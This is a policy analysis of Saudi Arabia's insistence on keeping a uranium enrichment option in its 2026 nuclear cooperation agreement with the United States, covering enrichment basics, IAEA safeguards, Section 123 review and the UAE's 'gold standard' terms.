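# Saudi Arabia's insistence on uranium enrichment in talks with the United States, and what it predicts about forgoing frontier AI

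## Enrichment, safeguards and American nuclear agreements

For more than a decade, Saudi Arabia refused to promise the United States that it would never enrich uranium, although Washington had made that promise a condition of nuclear cooperation. This refusal may help predict whether the kingdom would give up frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models and the ability to train them) if an international agreement set out to restrict who may have it. In July 2026 the two governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement that leaves open a path to enrichment. Congress was still reviewing the agreement on 4 December 2026. It would take effect after 14 December unless both chambers voted to stop it, according to an Associated Press report carried by ETV Bharat (2026), *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote*.

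### How enrichment works

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the lighter isotope, which most reactors and all uranium bombs depend on. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes are hard to separate chemically because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. The main difference between them is their mass, which differs by a little over one percent.

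A mill first extracts uranium from ore as a concentrate called yellowcake, which a conversion plant turns into uranium hexafluoride, a powder at room temperature. *The Devil's Work*, an article from a forum of the American Physical Society, explains that the powder turns directly into gas above about 60 degrees Celsius. The gas enters a centrifuge, a rotor that spins at very high speed. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, leaving the gas nearer the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect centrifuges in a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. The plant produces an enriched product and a depleted remainder known as tails.

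Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and research reactors typically use 5 to 20 percent, according to SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)*. Uranium above 20 percent counts as highly enriched. SciPython defines "weapons-grade" as 85 percent or more. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that opposes the Saudi agreement, puts the threshold at 90 percent and adds that a bomb is possible with less. These thresholds are conventions, and centrifuges work the same way above and below them.

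Five percent looks a long way from ninety. In terms of effort it isn't, and a short calculation shows why. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), which count how much sorting a plant has done rather than how much electricity it has used. The starting point is a value function, which Grasso (2007), in *Nuclear Fuel Enrichment Basilar Concepts*, sets out in a form equivalent to this one, where x is the share of uranium-235:

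V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the material approaches purity in either direction. The work a plant does is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in, with each stream weighted by its mass:

work = product × V(product) + tails × V(tails) − feed × V(feed)

If a plant enriches natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent uranium-235, and leaves tails at 0.3 percent, each kilogram of product at 5 percent requires (5 − 0.3) / (0.711 − 0.3) = 11.44 kilograms of feed and leaves 10.44 kilograms of tails. The value function is 2.650 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The separative work is 2.650 + 10.44 × 5.771 − 11.44 × 4.869, or about 7.2 SWU.

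That kilogram contains only 50 grams of uranium-235. For a fair comparison between levels the sum has to run per kilogram of uranium-235, and at 5 percent this means 20 kilograms of product and 144 SWU. The same calculation for the higher levels gives these results:

| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium that contains 1 kg of uranium-235 | SWU per kg of uranium | SWU per kg of uranium-235 | Part of the work of reaching 90% |
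|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 141 kg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 20 kg | 7.2 | 144 | 67% |
| 20% | 5 kg | 38.3 | 192 | 89% |
| 90% | 1.1 kg | 192.9 | 214 | 100% |

Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes about two thirds of the work of reaching weapons grade, and enriching it to 20 percent takes about nine tenths. Most of the work comes early because that is when there is the most uranium-238 to remove. Natural uranium contains about 140 kilograms of uranium-238 for each kilogram of uranium-235. At 5 percent enrichment only 19 of those kilograms remain, and at 20 percent only 4.

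A centrifuge's output depends on its feed, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* points out, and a "civil" plant that has been making reactor fuel has better feed at hand than natural uranium. With the same formula and the same tails, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent takes about 193 SWU from natural uranium, about 56 from a stock at 5 percent and about 18 from a stock at 20 percent. A plant of fixed capacity could therefore make weapons-grade uranium more than three times as fast from its own reactor fuel as from natural uranium, and about ten times as fast from 20 percent material.

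The formula leaves out several obstacles. The operator would need about 19 kilograms of 5 percent uranium for every kilogram of the final product, would have to rearrange the cascade or run the gas through it in batches, and would still have to design a weapon. Inspectors, if present, might well notice. But a plant is "civil" only because of its owner's purpose, which can change faster than a plant can be built. How soon the outside world would find out depends on the terms of inspection.

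### What inspectors may see

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which Saudi Arabia joined in 1988, obliges states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept inspections, or safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It does not forbid enrichment. Even the Arms Control Association accepts that the kingdom may legally enrich uranium under safeguards, although governments disagree about whether this is a right that suppliers must respect.

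The inspections are based on a comprehensive safeguards agreement between each such state and the IAEA. The state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and keeps accounts that inspectors check against what they find. The system is good at detecting diversion, the removal of declared material for a bomb. Inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing if a declared enrichment plant began enriching uranium to 90 percent, or if a few hundred kilograms of its 5 percent enriched uranium went missing.

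Inspectors are much less likely to find an undeclared plant. Routine inspections take place where nuclear material is present, and uranium ore does not count as nuclear material for this purpose. Mines can therefore fall outside inspections, as can workshops that build centrifuges but hold no uranium. In the early 1990s it emerged that Iraq and North Korea, both parties to the NPT, had pursued secret weapons work, which showed that checking declared material for diversion was not enough.

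The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. A state that brings it into force must report more, including its fuel-cycle research and relevant imports. Inspectors gain access to places that support a nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material, such as laboratories, centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, and can ask to see any building on a site at short notice. They may also take environmental samples over a wide area to look for traces of enrichment. The most important addition is complementary access, which lets inspectors visit undeclared locations to resolve an inconsistency or confirm that no nuclear activity is taking place there.

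These powers matter more for enrichment than for plutonium, because reactors are large and hard to hide, while centrifuges fit in a modest building or a tunnel. The Protocol is still no guarantee. Iran applied it under the 2015 nuclear deal but suspended it in 2021, three years after President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal.

No treaty obliges Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol, but refusing it puts the kingdom in a small minority. The IAEA counts 144 states with a protocol in force, plus Euratom, the European nuclear community, according to the Arms Control Association. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, or FDD (2026), a Washington think tank critical of the Saudi terms, counts 51 countries that have both a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States and an Additional Protocol in force. It counts two, Argentina and Brazil, that have only the agreement.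 They obtained their agreements when the Protocol was new, and they already ran a joint system for checking each other's nuclear accounts, which Saudi Arabia does not have with any neighbour. The 2026 agreement replaces the Protocol with a bilateral safeguards agreement, which gives inspectors extra rights only at the sites where activity under the American agreement takes place.

### Section 123 and the role of Congress

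Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the United States to have an agreement with a foreign country, known as a 123 agreement, before American companies can sell that country a reactor, its critical components or nuclear fuel. A licence alone is not enough. Smaller dealings can begin without an agreement. Between 2017 and 2019, the Department of Energy issued seven authorisations that let American firms discuss and market nuclear projects in Saudi Arabia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026). The law may also require foreign companies to get Washington's consent before exporting reactors that contain American technology to Saudi Arabia.

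The Act lists nine nonproliferation criteria. A partner without nuclear weapons must keep all its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, and whatever the United States supplies must stay under safeguards permanently. The partner may not use the supplies for weapons or any other military purpose, must protect them physically, and may not pass them on without American consent. The partner also needs American consent to enrich or reprocess the supplied material, and to store any resulting plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Reprocessing, the other route to a bomb besides enrichment, separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. If the partner tests a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States may demand everything back. The last criterion extends these conditions to material and facilities the partner produces with American technology.

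Section 123 does not require a partner to renounce enrichment. Its consent right covers what the United States supplied and what the partner made with it, so it would not cover uranium that a country mined itself and enriched in a plant of its own design. The demand for a binding promise never to enrich, part of the so-called gold standard, comes from American policy.

The Additional Protocol has slightly stronger legal backing. If a partner country has no Protocol in force, the defence authorisation act for 2020 bars the executive from sending Congress the proliferation assessment that must accompany a 123 agreement. The president can lift the bar by reporting to Congress on the proposed agreement. The Trump administration sent its report on Saudi Arabia in November 2025.

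Once the president has determined in writing that an agreement will promote American security and poses no unreasonable risk to it, Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review it. The foreign affairs committees take the first 30 days and the full chambers the other 60. Long recesses do not count, which is why an agreement that the administration submitted on 24 August could still be under review in December.

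An agreement that meets all nine criteria takes effect at the end of the 90 days unless Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval. The president can veto that resolution, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If the president has exempted the agreement from any of the criteria, it cannot take effect until both chambers pass a joint resolution of approval. Congress may also attach conditions by separate legislation, as it did with export licences under the agreement with China.

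The Saudi agreement is the kind that takes effect by default, but that does not mean it carries little risk of proliferation. The nine criteria do not cover the matters in dispute, enrichment and the Additional Protocol, so an agreement can omit both safeguards that the critics want and still qualify for the easier procedure, as the 2026 agreement did. In early December, WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, another printing of the Associated Press report, said that congressional aides in both parties expected a close Senate vote on a resolution of disapproval and doubted that there were enough votes to override a veto.

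### The Saudi programme

Saudi Arabia's nuclear programme so far consists mostly of plans. The kingdom founded its atomic energy agency, the King Abdullah City for Atomic and Renewable Energy, in 2010. In July 2017 the government approved a National Project for Atomic Energy, with plans for large and small reactors to generate electricity and desalinate seawater. The kingdom has a clear reason to want other sources of power, since oil and gas generated about 99 percent of its electricity in 2023.

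Progress has been slow. In *Navigating a New Era for Nuclear Energy in the Middle East*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Albalawi (2026) traces how earlier construction plans shrank to two reactors. Both are planned for Khor Duweihin, on the coast between the borders with Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, with a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts each. Riyadh invited technical bids in May 2022 and has extended the process several times. State-owned or state-backed companies from China, France, Russia and South Korea have bid. American companies have not submitted full bids because there is no 123 agreement, although Albalawi reports that the Saudis have consistently said they would prefer an American supplier.

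The kingdom has one reactor, a low-power research machine in Riyadh. Construction began in 2018 with an Argentine company, and in September 2026 the Arms Control Association described the reactor as complete but without fuel. The country has no known enrichment plant, no other facility that could produce material for a bomb, and no spent fuel to reprocess. Saudi ministers have said since 2019 that they want the whole fuel cycle, from ore to finished fuel, but in the enrichment dispute with Washington they are defending an option rather than an existing industry.

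Some doubts remain about whether Saudi Arabia has other nuclear facilities. In 2020 newspapers cited Western officials who said that China had helped the kingdom build a mill for uranium ore, which Saudi authorities denied. Other reports pointed to a possible undeclared site near al Uyaynah, on which Riyadh declined to comment. The Arms Control Association, which is critical of the Saudi position, finds no evidence that the kingdom has broken its NPT obligations, and press reports citing unnamed officials are weak grounds for concluding otherwise. But complementary access under the Protocol would let the IAEA follow up such reports. Without the Protocol, the agency depends much more on what Riyadh chooses to show.

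For years the IAEA saw even less in Saudi Arabia than a normal safeguards agreement allows. The country has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force since 2009, but with a Small Quantities Protocol. This does the opposite of an Additional Protocol by suspending most inspection procedures for a state with very little nuclear material. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has called such protocols a "weakness" of the nonproliferation system and has pressed the states that still have them to amend or cancel them.

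The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, told the IAEA's General Conference in September 2023 that the kingdom had decided to rescind its Small Quantities Protocol. A year later, VOA reported, he told the same meeting that the kingdom had submitted the formal request only in July 2024. Published accounts differ on what followed. UNIDIR's *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* (2025) places the rescission in November 2024, and the Arms Control Association writes that Riyadh negotiated a comprehensive safeguards agreement that year. The IAEA's own circular, *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy* (2024), shows that an exchange of letters cancelled the protocol with effect from 31 December 2024 and left the safeguards agreement itself unchanged.

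The change was a real improvement, but Saudi Arabia gave up little by making it. Loading nuclear material into the Riyadh reactor would anyway have voided the exemptions that kept inspections light, as Al Arabiya's *Saudi Arabia says it plans tougher IAEA checks on its nuclear activities* (2023) noted when the prince made his first announcement. By contrast, nothing in the reactor programme required the kingdom to accept the Additional Protocol, and it has not done so.

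## The right to enrich and the Saudi case for it

Saudi officials usually defend their position on enrichment by calling enrichment a right. They may mean that no treaty forbids the kingdom to enrich uranium, that the NPT grants it permission to do so, or that countries with the technology must help it. They may also simply be announcing that the kingdom intends to enrich.

The NPT does not forbid peaceful enrichment under safeguards, as William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, told the US Senate in 1968. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil have enriched uranium as treaty members without nuclear weapons. The claims about permission and help are harder to settle, and both depend on Article IV.

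### How governments read Article IV

Under Article IV, nothing in the treaty "shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right" of its parties to "develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". They hold this right "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". Article II contains the promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, so the right does not cover a weapons programme.

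The article does not mention enrichment, but Iran and many developing countries argue that it covers enrichment because making fuel is an ordinary part of producing nuclear energy. They can also cite the final document of the treaty's 2010 review conference, which the United States joined in adopting. It called for respect for each country's fuel-cycle policies.

The American government reads the same words narrowly. Wendy Sherman, then its chief negotiator with Iran, told the Senate in October 2013 that Article IV does not address enrichment and that the United States had always taken this view. On this reading, a state may enrich under safeguards, but other states don't have to treat enrichment as its right.

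The treaty's wording fits a reading in between. A clause against interpreting the treaty as "affecting" a right protects a freedom that states already had rather than creating a new one. Saudi Arabia can therefore lawfully enrich uranium under safeguards, and the United States can lawfully refuse to sell reactors to a country that plans to enrich. The word "inalienable" changes little, because a state can keep a right and still promise not to use it. The United Arab Emirates made that promise to Washington in 2009. The UN Security Council can also restrict the right, as it did in 2006 when it ordered Iran to suspend enrichment.

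The claim that other countries must help has a weaker basis. Article IV also commits the parties to "facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment, materials and information. At an IAEA ministerial conference in Washington in October 2022, Saudi Arabia (2022) called on exporting countries to supply nuclear technology "without additional requirements outside the framework and provisions of the Treaty". Those terms would rule out both the American demand that it renounce enrichment and any demand that it accept the Additional Protocol.

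Suppliers have never accepted such a duty, and "fullest possible" leaves them to judge what is possible. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 states that coordinate their nuclear exports, tightened its guidelines on enrichment in 2011. Members should now supply enrichment technology only to a country that has an Additional Protocol in force or, until it does, comparable safeguards that the IAEA's board has approved. The Arms Control Association notes that the guidelines are not binding, but Einhorn (2018), a former State Department adviser on nonproliferation, wrote in *Nuclear Energy and Proliferation in the Middle East* that no member was transferring such technology to states without nuclear weapons.

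### What Saudi officials have said

Saudi Arabia's position was softer in 2008, when it signed a memorandum of understanding with the United States that recorded its "intent to rely on existing international markets for nuclear fuel services" as an alternative to enrichment and reprocessing (quoted in Squassoni 2023, *Nuclear Mirage*). A statement of intent is much weaker than a renunciation, and the kingdom was free to change its position.

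By 2017 it had done so. On 30 October that year Hashim Yamani, the head of the kingdom's atomic energy agency, told an IAEA conference that producing uranium at home was "our first step towards self-sufficiency in producing nuclear fuel", according to Al Arabiya's *Saudi Arabia to extract uranium for a ‘self-sufficient’ nuclear program* (2017). He was talking about mining, but a country with the usual kind of power reactor can't be self-sufficient in fuel unless it also enriches uranium. In 2018 the energy minister, Khalid al-Falih, argued that it would be unnatural to import enriched uranium when the kingdom had its own ore. His successor, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, committed in 2019 to enriching domestic uranium for the planned reactors, according to Caggiano (2023), *Saudi Arabia Aiming for Complete Nuclear Fuel Cycle*.

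In January 2022 the prince told a mining conference in Riyadh that the kingdom had "a huge amount of uranium resource", which he wanted to sell abroad as well as use at home (S&P Global, 2022). On 11 January 2023 he told the same annual forum that Saudi Arabia would use its uranium for "the entire nuclear fuel cycle". It would make yellowcake, enrich uranium to low levels and turn it into finished fuel, both for use at home and for export. He also said that the kingdom might form joint ventures with "willing partners" and would respect its international commitments (Naar, 2023, *Saudi Arabia plans to use domestic uranium for entire nuclear fuel cycle*).

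In its statement to the IAEA's General Conference that September, Saudi Arabia (2023) combined the claim of right with the commercial plan, affirming its "inherent right to benefit from peaceful nuclear technology including the nuclear fuel cycle" and its right to profit from its uranium ores. Saudi Arabia's (2024) statement to the same conference a year later contains neither claim. The prince devoted much of the 2024 speech to safeguards and emergency planning, so the omission need not mean a change of policy.

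Within four months, the energy minister, Abdulaziz bin Salman, made the plan to enrich uranium explicit. "We will enrich it and we will sell it," he told a forum on local supply chains in Dhahran on 13 January 2025 (Reuters, *Saudi Arabia plans to enrich and sell uranium, energy minister says*, 2025). In Asharq Al-Awsat's account, *Abdulaziz bin Salman*, he addressed "anyone doubting our mining capabilities" and promised to "mine, process, and enrich uranium". A few months later, at a preparatory meeting in New York for the NPT review conference, the Saudi delegate Sarah al-Quba'a returned to the legal argument. According to Saudi Gazette (2025), she said the treaty "guarantees" the right to develop, produce and use peaceful nuclear energy.

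The prince spoke more carefully in Vienna on 14 September 2026, while the American agreement was before Congress. According to *وزير الطاقة*, in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, he invoked the inherent right of all NPT parties to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". He said the kingdom would produce yellowcake and develop the "value chain" connected with it, as far as this made economic sense. He did not mention enrichment. The American energy secretary, also in Vienna, said there were no plans for enrichment in Saudi Arabia, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Siasat Daily's *Saudi Arabia discovers 110M tonnes of uranium ore in Madinah*.

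The prince has been most explicit in front of mining and business audiences at home. At the IAEA he has preferred "fuel cycle" and "value chain", terms that may or may not include enrichment. A handful of speeches is too few to prove that he chooses his words by audience, but they show that the declared intention to enrich has survived changes of minister and of American president. Its timing has stayed vague.

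### Ore, fuel and exports

Saudi Arabia argues that it has uranium worth using, that it needs a secure supply of fuel, that it could earn money from exports, and that the treaty entitles it to the same treatment as other members. The first three claims are economic and depend on how much fuel the kingdom will need.

Suppose that the two planned reactors, with 2.8 gigawatts between them, run 90 percent of the time, turn 35 percent of their heat into electricity and draw 50 gigawatt-days of heat from each tonne of fuel, which are typical values for modern reactors. Their yearly consumption is then

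2.8 / 0.35 × 365 × 0.9 / 50 = about 53 tonnes of fuel.

Each kilogram of 5 percent fuel takes 7.2 SWU and 11.44 kilograms of natural uranium, so two Saudi reactors would need about 380,000 SWU and 600 tonnes of natural uranium a year. That is less than a tenth of the enrichment capacity of the European company Urenco's plant in New Mexico, which is more than 4 million SWU a year. The French company Orano has a plant with a capacity of about 7.5 million.

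Saudi reactor plans were once much larger. After 2010 officials spoke of 16 reactors, and as late as 2022 the goal was 17 gigawatts by 2040. By the same arithmetic, that capacity would need about 2.3 million SWU a year, enough to give a commercial enrichment plant a solid domestic market. The enrichment plan did not shrink when the reactor programme later did. Squassoni finds the Saudi interest in the fuel cycle out of proportion to the remaining reactor plans.

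It is also doubtful that the kingdom has uranium worth mining. Yamani described its ore in 2017 as "proven to be economically efficient", but *Uranium 2022: Resources, Production and Demand*, the joint survey by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, found that the known deposits would be "severely uneconomic" to mine, as quoted by the Arms Control Association. Other deposits were only "inferred", which means that geologists had estimated them from limited evidence.

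The best Saudi reply is that uranium can be profitable as a by-product even where a uranium mine would not be, because the main product covers most of the cost. The kingdom is the world's second-largest exporter of phosphate fertiliser, and the phosphoric acid used to make it contains traces of uranium. The prince said in 2026 that trials with Orano had given promising economic results. American fertiliser plants recovered uranium this way for years, until low uranium prices made it unprofitable in the 1990s, so the method works, but its profitability depends on the uranium price.

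He also announced 114 million tonnes of ore at Jabal Sayid, near Medina, where the state mining company Maaden and the American company MP Materials plan to process rare earths and recover the uranium that comes with them. He did not give the ore's uranium content, which determines how long the deposit could supply the two reactors. At 100 grams per tonne, it would hold 11,400 tonnes of uranium, about 19 years' supply before processing losses. At 20 grams, it would hold less than four years' supply.

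Even if Saudi Arabia's uranium ore were good, that would justify mining it, not enriching it. Kazakhstan and Australia are among the world's largest uranium producers, and neither has a commercial enrichment plant. The Netherlands and Japan enrich uranium without mining any. A country that wants to sell something more valuable than yellowcake could stop at converting it to uranium hexafluoride, the step before enrichment. Brookings, a Washington research institution, proposed in 2024 that the United States help the kingdom build a conversion plant, since uranium hexafluoride was in short supply worldwide.

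Fuel security is a more serious argument. Reactors that supply a country's electricity and fresh water are a long commitment, and a foreign supplier may become hostile in that time. But fuel is compact enough that the kingdom, using 53 tonnes a year, could store several years' worth. It could also buy from competing companies in Europe, Russia and China. The IAEA also keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose supply fails for political reasons.

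Brookings suggested another form of insurance, a Saudi stake in an American enrichment company that would entitle the kingdom to part of the output. Riyadh can reasonably object that it might lose access to that uranium if relations with the United States broke down. Iran bought into Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, in the 1970s, and after the 1979 revolution it never received the enriched uranium it expected. Squassoni thinks this history may put the Saudis off.

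The same objection applies to the plant that Saudi officials reportedly wanted the United States to build in the kingdom. Brookings expected that, to protect the technology, only Americans could operate the plant, no Saudis could enter it, and it might have a remote shutdown mechanism. If relations broke down, such a plant might stop, just as deliveries from abroad might. Only a plant that Saudis could run themselves would make the kingdom independent, and Saudi Arabia would first have to learn or buy the technology.

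The export argument has become somewhat stronger. Russia supplied about a quarter of the enriched uranium that the United States used in 2024, and American law shuts out Russian reactor fuel after 2028, so other suppliers will have to fill the gap. A Saudi plant would probably arrive late, though. According to Squassoni, Urenco had proven centrifuges and long experience, yet took ten years from the start of licensing in New Mexico to the first working cascades. Brookings called enrichment for export a risky business decision for a newcomer facing efficient competitors and an uncertain market. Saudi Arabia can afford such risks, and states do build industries before they are profitable. The export argument is therefore a reason to try enrichment at some point, but a weak reason to reject American terms over it.

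### Equal treatment

The fourth premise is that Saudi Arabia should not have to promise never to enrich uranium when Japan and Brazil may do so under the NPT. This premise does not depend on geology or prices. Other suppliers have asked for less than such a promise. Einhorn notes that South Korea's nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia lets the kingdom enrich uranium up to 20 percent without Seoul's permission. Many governments would find it humiliating to give up a right that their peers keep, whatever they planned to do with it.

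The Saudi argument is weakest where it moves from an equal right to equal terms of sale. Under Article IV, the treaty cannot be read to forbid Saudi Arabia what other members may do, but the article does not oblige the United States to offer every customer the same contract. The kingdom also does not always argue for equality. In his 2026 speech, Prince Abdulaziz objected to judging all countries by "a single model" and contrasted the kingdom with neighbours that lack its resources, an apparent reference to the Emirates. He was asking for different treatment because of Saudi ore. The ore is irrelevant to a right that every party to the treaty holds, but if it is the basis for special treatment, the poor quality of the known deposits matters a great deal.

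### Holding an option and using it

Most of these objections concern building an enrichment plant, but Riyadh's dispute with Washington has mainly been about whether it must promise never to build one. A government can reasonably refuse to permanently give up something it would not buy today, because prices, technology and neighbours may all change. This is the strongest defence of the Saudi position, and the fact that the deposits are "severely uneconomic" barely weakens it.

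The option's value depends on its purpose, and an enrichment plant has uses unrelated to selling fuel. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. At 214 SWU per kilogram, producing that amount takes about 5,350 SWU. A plant just big enough to supply the two reactors would be far too small to compete with Urenco, but it could in principle produce enough highly enriched uranium for about 70 bombs a year once its operators had rearranged the cascades. The plant could therefore be a poor investment and still be valuable to Saudi leaders, though this capacity does not show what they intend.

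According to Einhorn, Egypt, Turkey and Jordan might resist a ban on enrichment because they see the technology as a sovereign right, believe it would help their energy supply, or want to keep open a path to weapons. For Saudi Arabia, he gave a more specific reason, which was that Iran might become able to build a bomb quickly. Saudi speeches on the fuel cycle emphasize the sovereign right and industry. Both motives may be sincere, but neither rules out a desire to keep open a path to weapons.

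A government that mainly wants to keep its options open should object much more to a permanent ban on enrichment than to a temporary one. Saudi Arabia would lose little by waiting, since it is years away from having a reactor to fuel. Einhorn proposed a ban of around 20 years, and Brookings proposed a moratorium of perhaps ten. Both assumed that Riyadh would never agree to give up enrichment permanently.

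The Saudi case explains that refusal fairly well, but not the refusal of the Additional Protocol, which would let the kingdom mine, enrich and export as much uranium as it liked under inspection. It also doesn't explain why the government was content to buy its fuel on the market in 2008 but had changed its mind by 2017, since its rights under the NPT were the same in both years. Over that period, Iran's enrichment programme grew from a few thousand centrifuges into an industry that the United States and five other powers formally accepted in the 2015 nuclear deal.

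## The gold standard and the Saudi refusal

Saudi Arabia refused to promise not to enrich uranium. Its neighbour, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), had made that promise in a 123 agreement with the United States in 2009, and people in Washington began to call such terms the gold standard.

### What the UAE promised

Under Article 7 of the *Agreement for Cooperation* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2009), the UAE "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory" and may not engage there in activities "for, or relating to, the enrichment or reprocessing of material". The ban covers all uranium in the country, whoever supplied it, and "relating to" seems to extend it beyond working plants to preparatory work.

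If the UAE breaks the ban, the United States may stop cooperating, demand the return of what it supplied, and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. It must pay a fair price for whatever it takes back. If the breach was not deliberate and can be fixed, the United States must try to give the UAE time to fix it. These penalties affect only cooperation with the United States. The Arms Control Association reported in 2009 that critics were already noting that the restriction did not apply to other suppliers, such as France.

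The agreement runs for 30 years, but the ban can last longer. Article 17 keeps the ban in force as long as material, equipment or components covered by the agreement remain in the country and are still usable. A country that builds American parts into its reactors would be bound as long as those reactors run, and probably longer.

A minute on inspections, attached to the agreement, required the UAE to give up its Small Quantities Protocol and bring the Additional Protocol into force before Washington would license any exports. The UAE did so in December 2010. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for Congress (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), uses "gold standard" for the ban alone, while *U.S., Saudi Arabia Announce Nuclear Cooperation* (Davenport, 2025) also includes the Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia refused both the ban and the Additional Protocol.

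The UAE got several things in return. Article 12 does not affect its rights under the NPT, so it could promise not to enrich without conceding that it had no right to do so. The United States promised to "endeavor" to secure a reliable supply of fuel. It also agreed in advance that the UAE could send spent fuel to France or Britain for reprocessing. Only Japan, Switzerland and Norway had received that kind of consent before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation* (2010).

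The UAE also obtained US confirmation that its terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If one of those countries gets a better deal, the UAE may ask for the details and for talks about "the possibility of amending" its own agreement. The UAE has no other remedy, so better terms for Riyadh would not release it from Article 7 unless Washington agreed to change it.

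The clause came from a 1981 agreement with Egypt, which had obtained the same assurance. Washington therefore had to make the UAE's terms at least as strict as Egypt's, according to the Congressional Research Service. It set a much stricter standard for the UAE, and from then on Abu Dhabi could ask for any concession that Saudi Arabia received.

The two governments signed a first version in January 2009 without Article 7, which contains the ban. Leading members of Congress objected that this version would not stop the UAE from enriching uranium, and after President Obama took office the governments reopened the text and signed a new version in May that included the ban. But the UAE had already announced in the spring of 2008 that it would forgo enrichment and buy its fuel abroad, and in October 2009 it wrote the ban into its own law. American negotiators had turned an existing Emirati policy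 into an obligation rather than persuading a reluctant government to give up enrichment.

### Promises that bind less

Several weaker commitments are easy to confuse with the gold standard. Suppose that, 20 years after signing a 123 agreement, a country that mines its own uranium builds a centrifuge plant without American help. Under the UAE's terms, the country would be in breach even before it started running the plant.

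The country would breach an ordinary consent right only if it fed the plant material covered by that right. Einhorn (2018), in *US-Saudi civil nuclear negotiations*, writes that most partners have to request consent case by case and know they will be refused, while Japan, China, India and Euratom have consent in advance.

A moratorium would forbid the plant only temporarily. Canada accepted something similar in 2008, when it temporarily gave up its freedom to import enrichment technology while supplier countries negotiated common rules. If a country had only stated that it did not intend to enrich, building the plant would embarrass its government but break no obligation. A country that had simply not built a plant, without promising anything, could start whenever it liked.

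As far as anyone knows, Saudi Arabia has not enriched uranium. In 2016, according to Einhorn, officials of its atomic energy agency said they had no current plans to do so and did not expect any for the next 25 years. The kingdom was nevertheless refusing to sign away the option.

### What other states answered

American efforts to restrict enrichment began before the UAE agreement. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed confining the technology to the few countries that already had it, and many other countries objected that this would violate their rights. Hibbs (2012), in *Negotiating Nuclear Cooperation Agreements*, writes that after 2009 the State Department wanted the UAE's terms in all new agreements, while the Energy Department, like the American nuclear industry, preferred to decide case by case. By 2012 negotiators were supposed to seek a ban in nearly every agreement, and exceptions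 needed the approval of the secretaries of state and energy.

Taiwan was the second partner to accept the ban, in an agreement that Obama sent to Congress in January 2014, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *A Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* (2014) records. Legislators were still asking that year, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-579*, whether every partner should have to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, but in practice the other partners refused.

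| Partner | Date | What Washington sought | Answer | Alternatives to American supply | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | In force December 2009 | Binding ban and Additional Protocol | Accepted both | Nuclear agreements with France and South Korea; chose South Korean reactors | U.S. House of Representatives; Congressional Research Service |
| Taiwan | Sent to Congress January 2014 | Binding ban | Accepted | Few: it built its nuclear industry with American companies | U.S. House of Representatives; Einhorn; Hibbs |
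| Vietnam | In force 2014 | Binding ban at first | Refused; stated in the preamble that it did not intend to enrich or reprocess | Russian and Japanese reactors, Russian fuel | Einhorn; Hibbs |
| Jordan | Talks delayed in 2009–10, later stalled | Binding ban | Refused | French or Canadian reactors; later a deal with Russia | Congressional Research Service; Hibbs; Einhorn |
| South Korea | Renewal talks under way in 2012 | No enrichment or reprocessing | Refused; asked for the freedom to reprocess that Japan had | Its own reactor industry | Hibbs |
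| Saudi Arabia | Talks in 2012, 2018 and after 2021 | Binding ban and Additional Protocol | Refused both | Bidders from China, France, Russia and South Korea | Congressional Research Service |

Only two of the 26 American agreements in force, those with the UAE and Taiwan, meet the gold standard, according to *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026).

Hibbs attributed the different answers to leverage. Taiwan depended heavily on the United States, which had enforced a policy of no enrichment there for four decades. Vietnam and Jordan could buy reactors elsewhere and had little reason to concede. This explanation fits those three cases well, but not the UAE, which also had alternatives. Within weeks of its agreement with the United States taking effect, the UAE chose a South Korean company to build its reactors.

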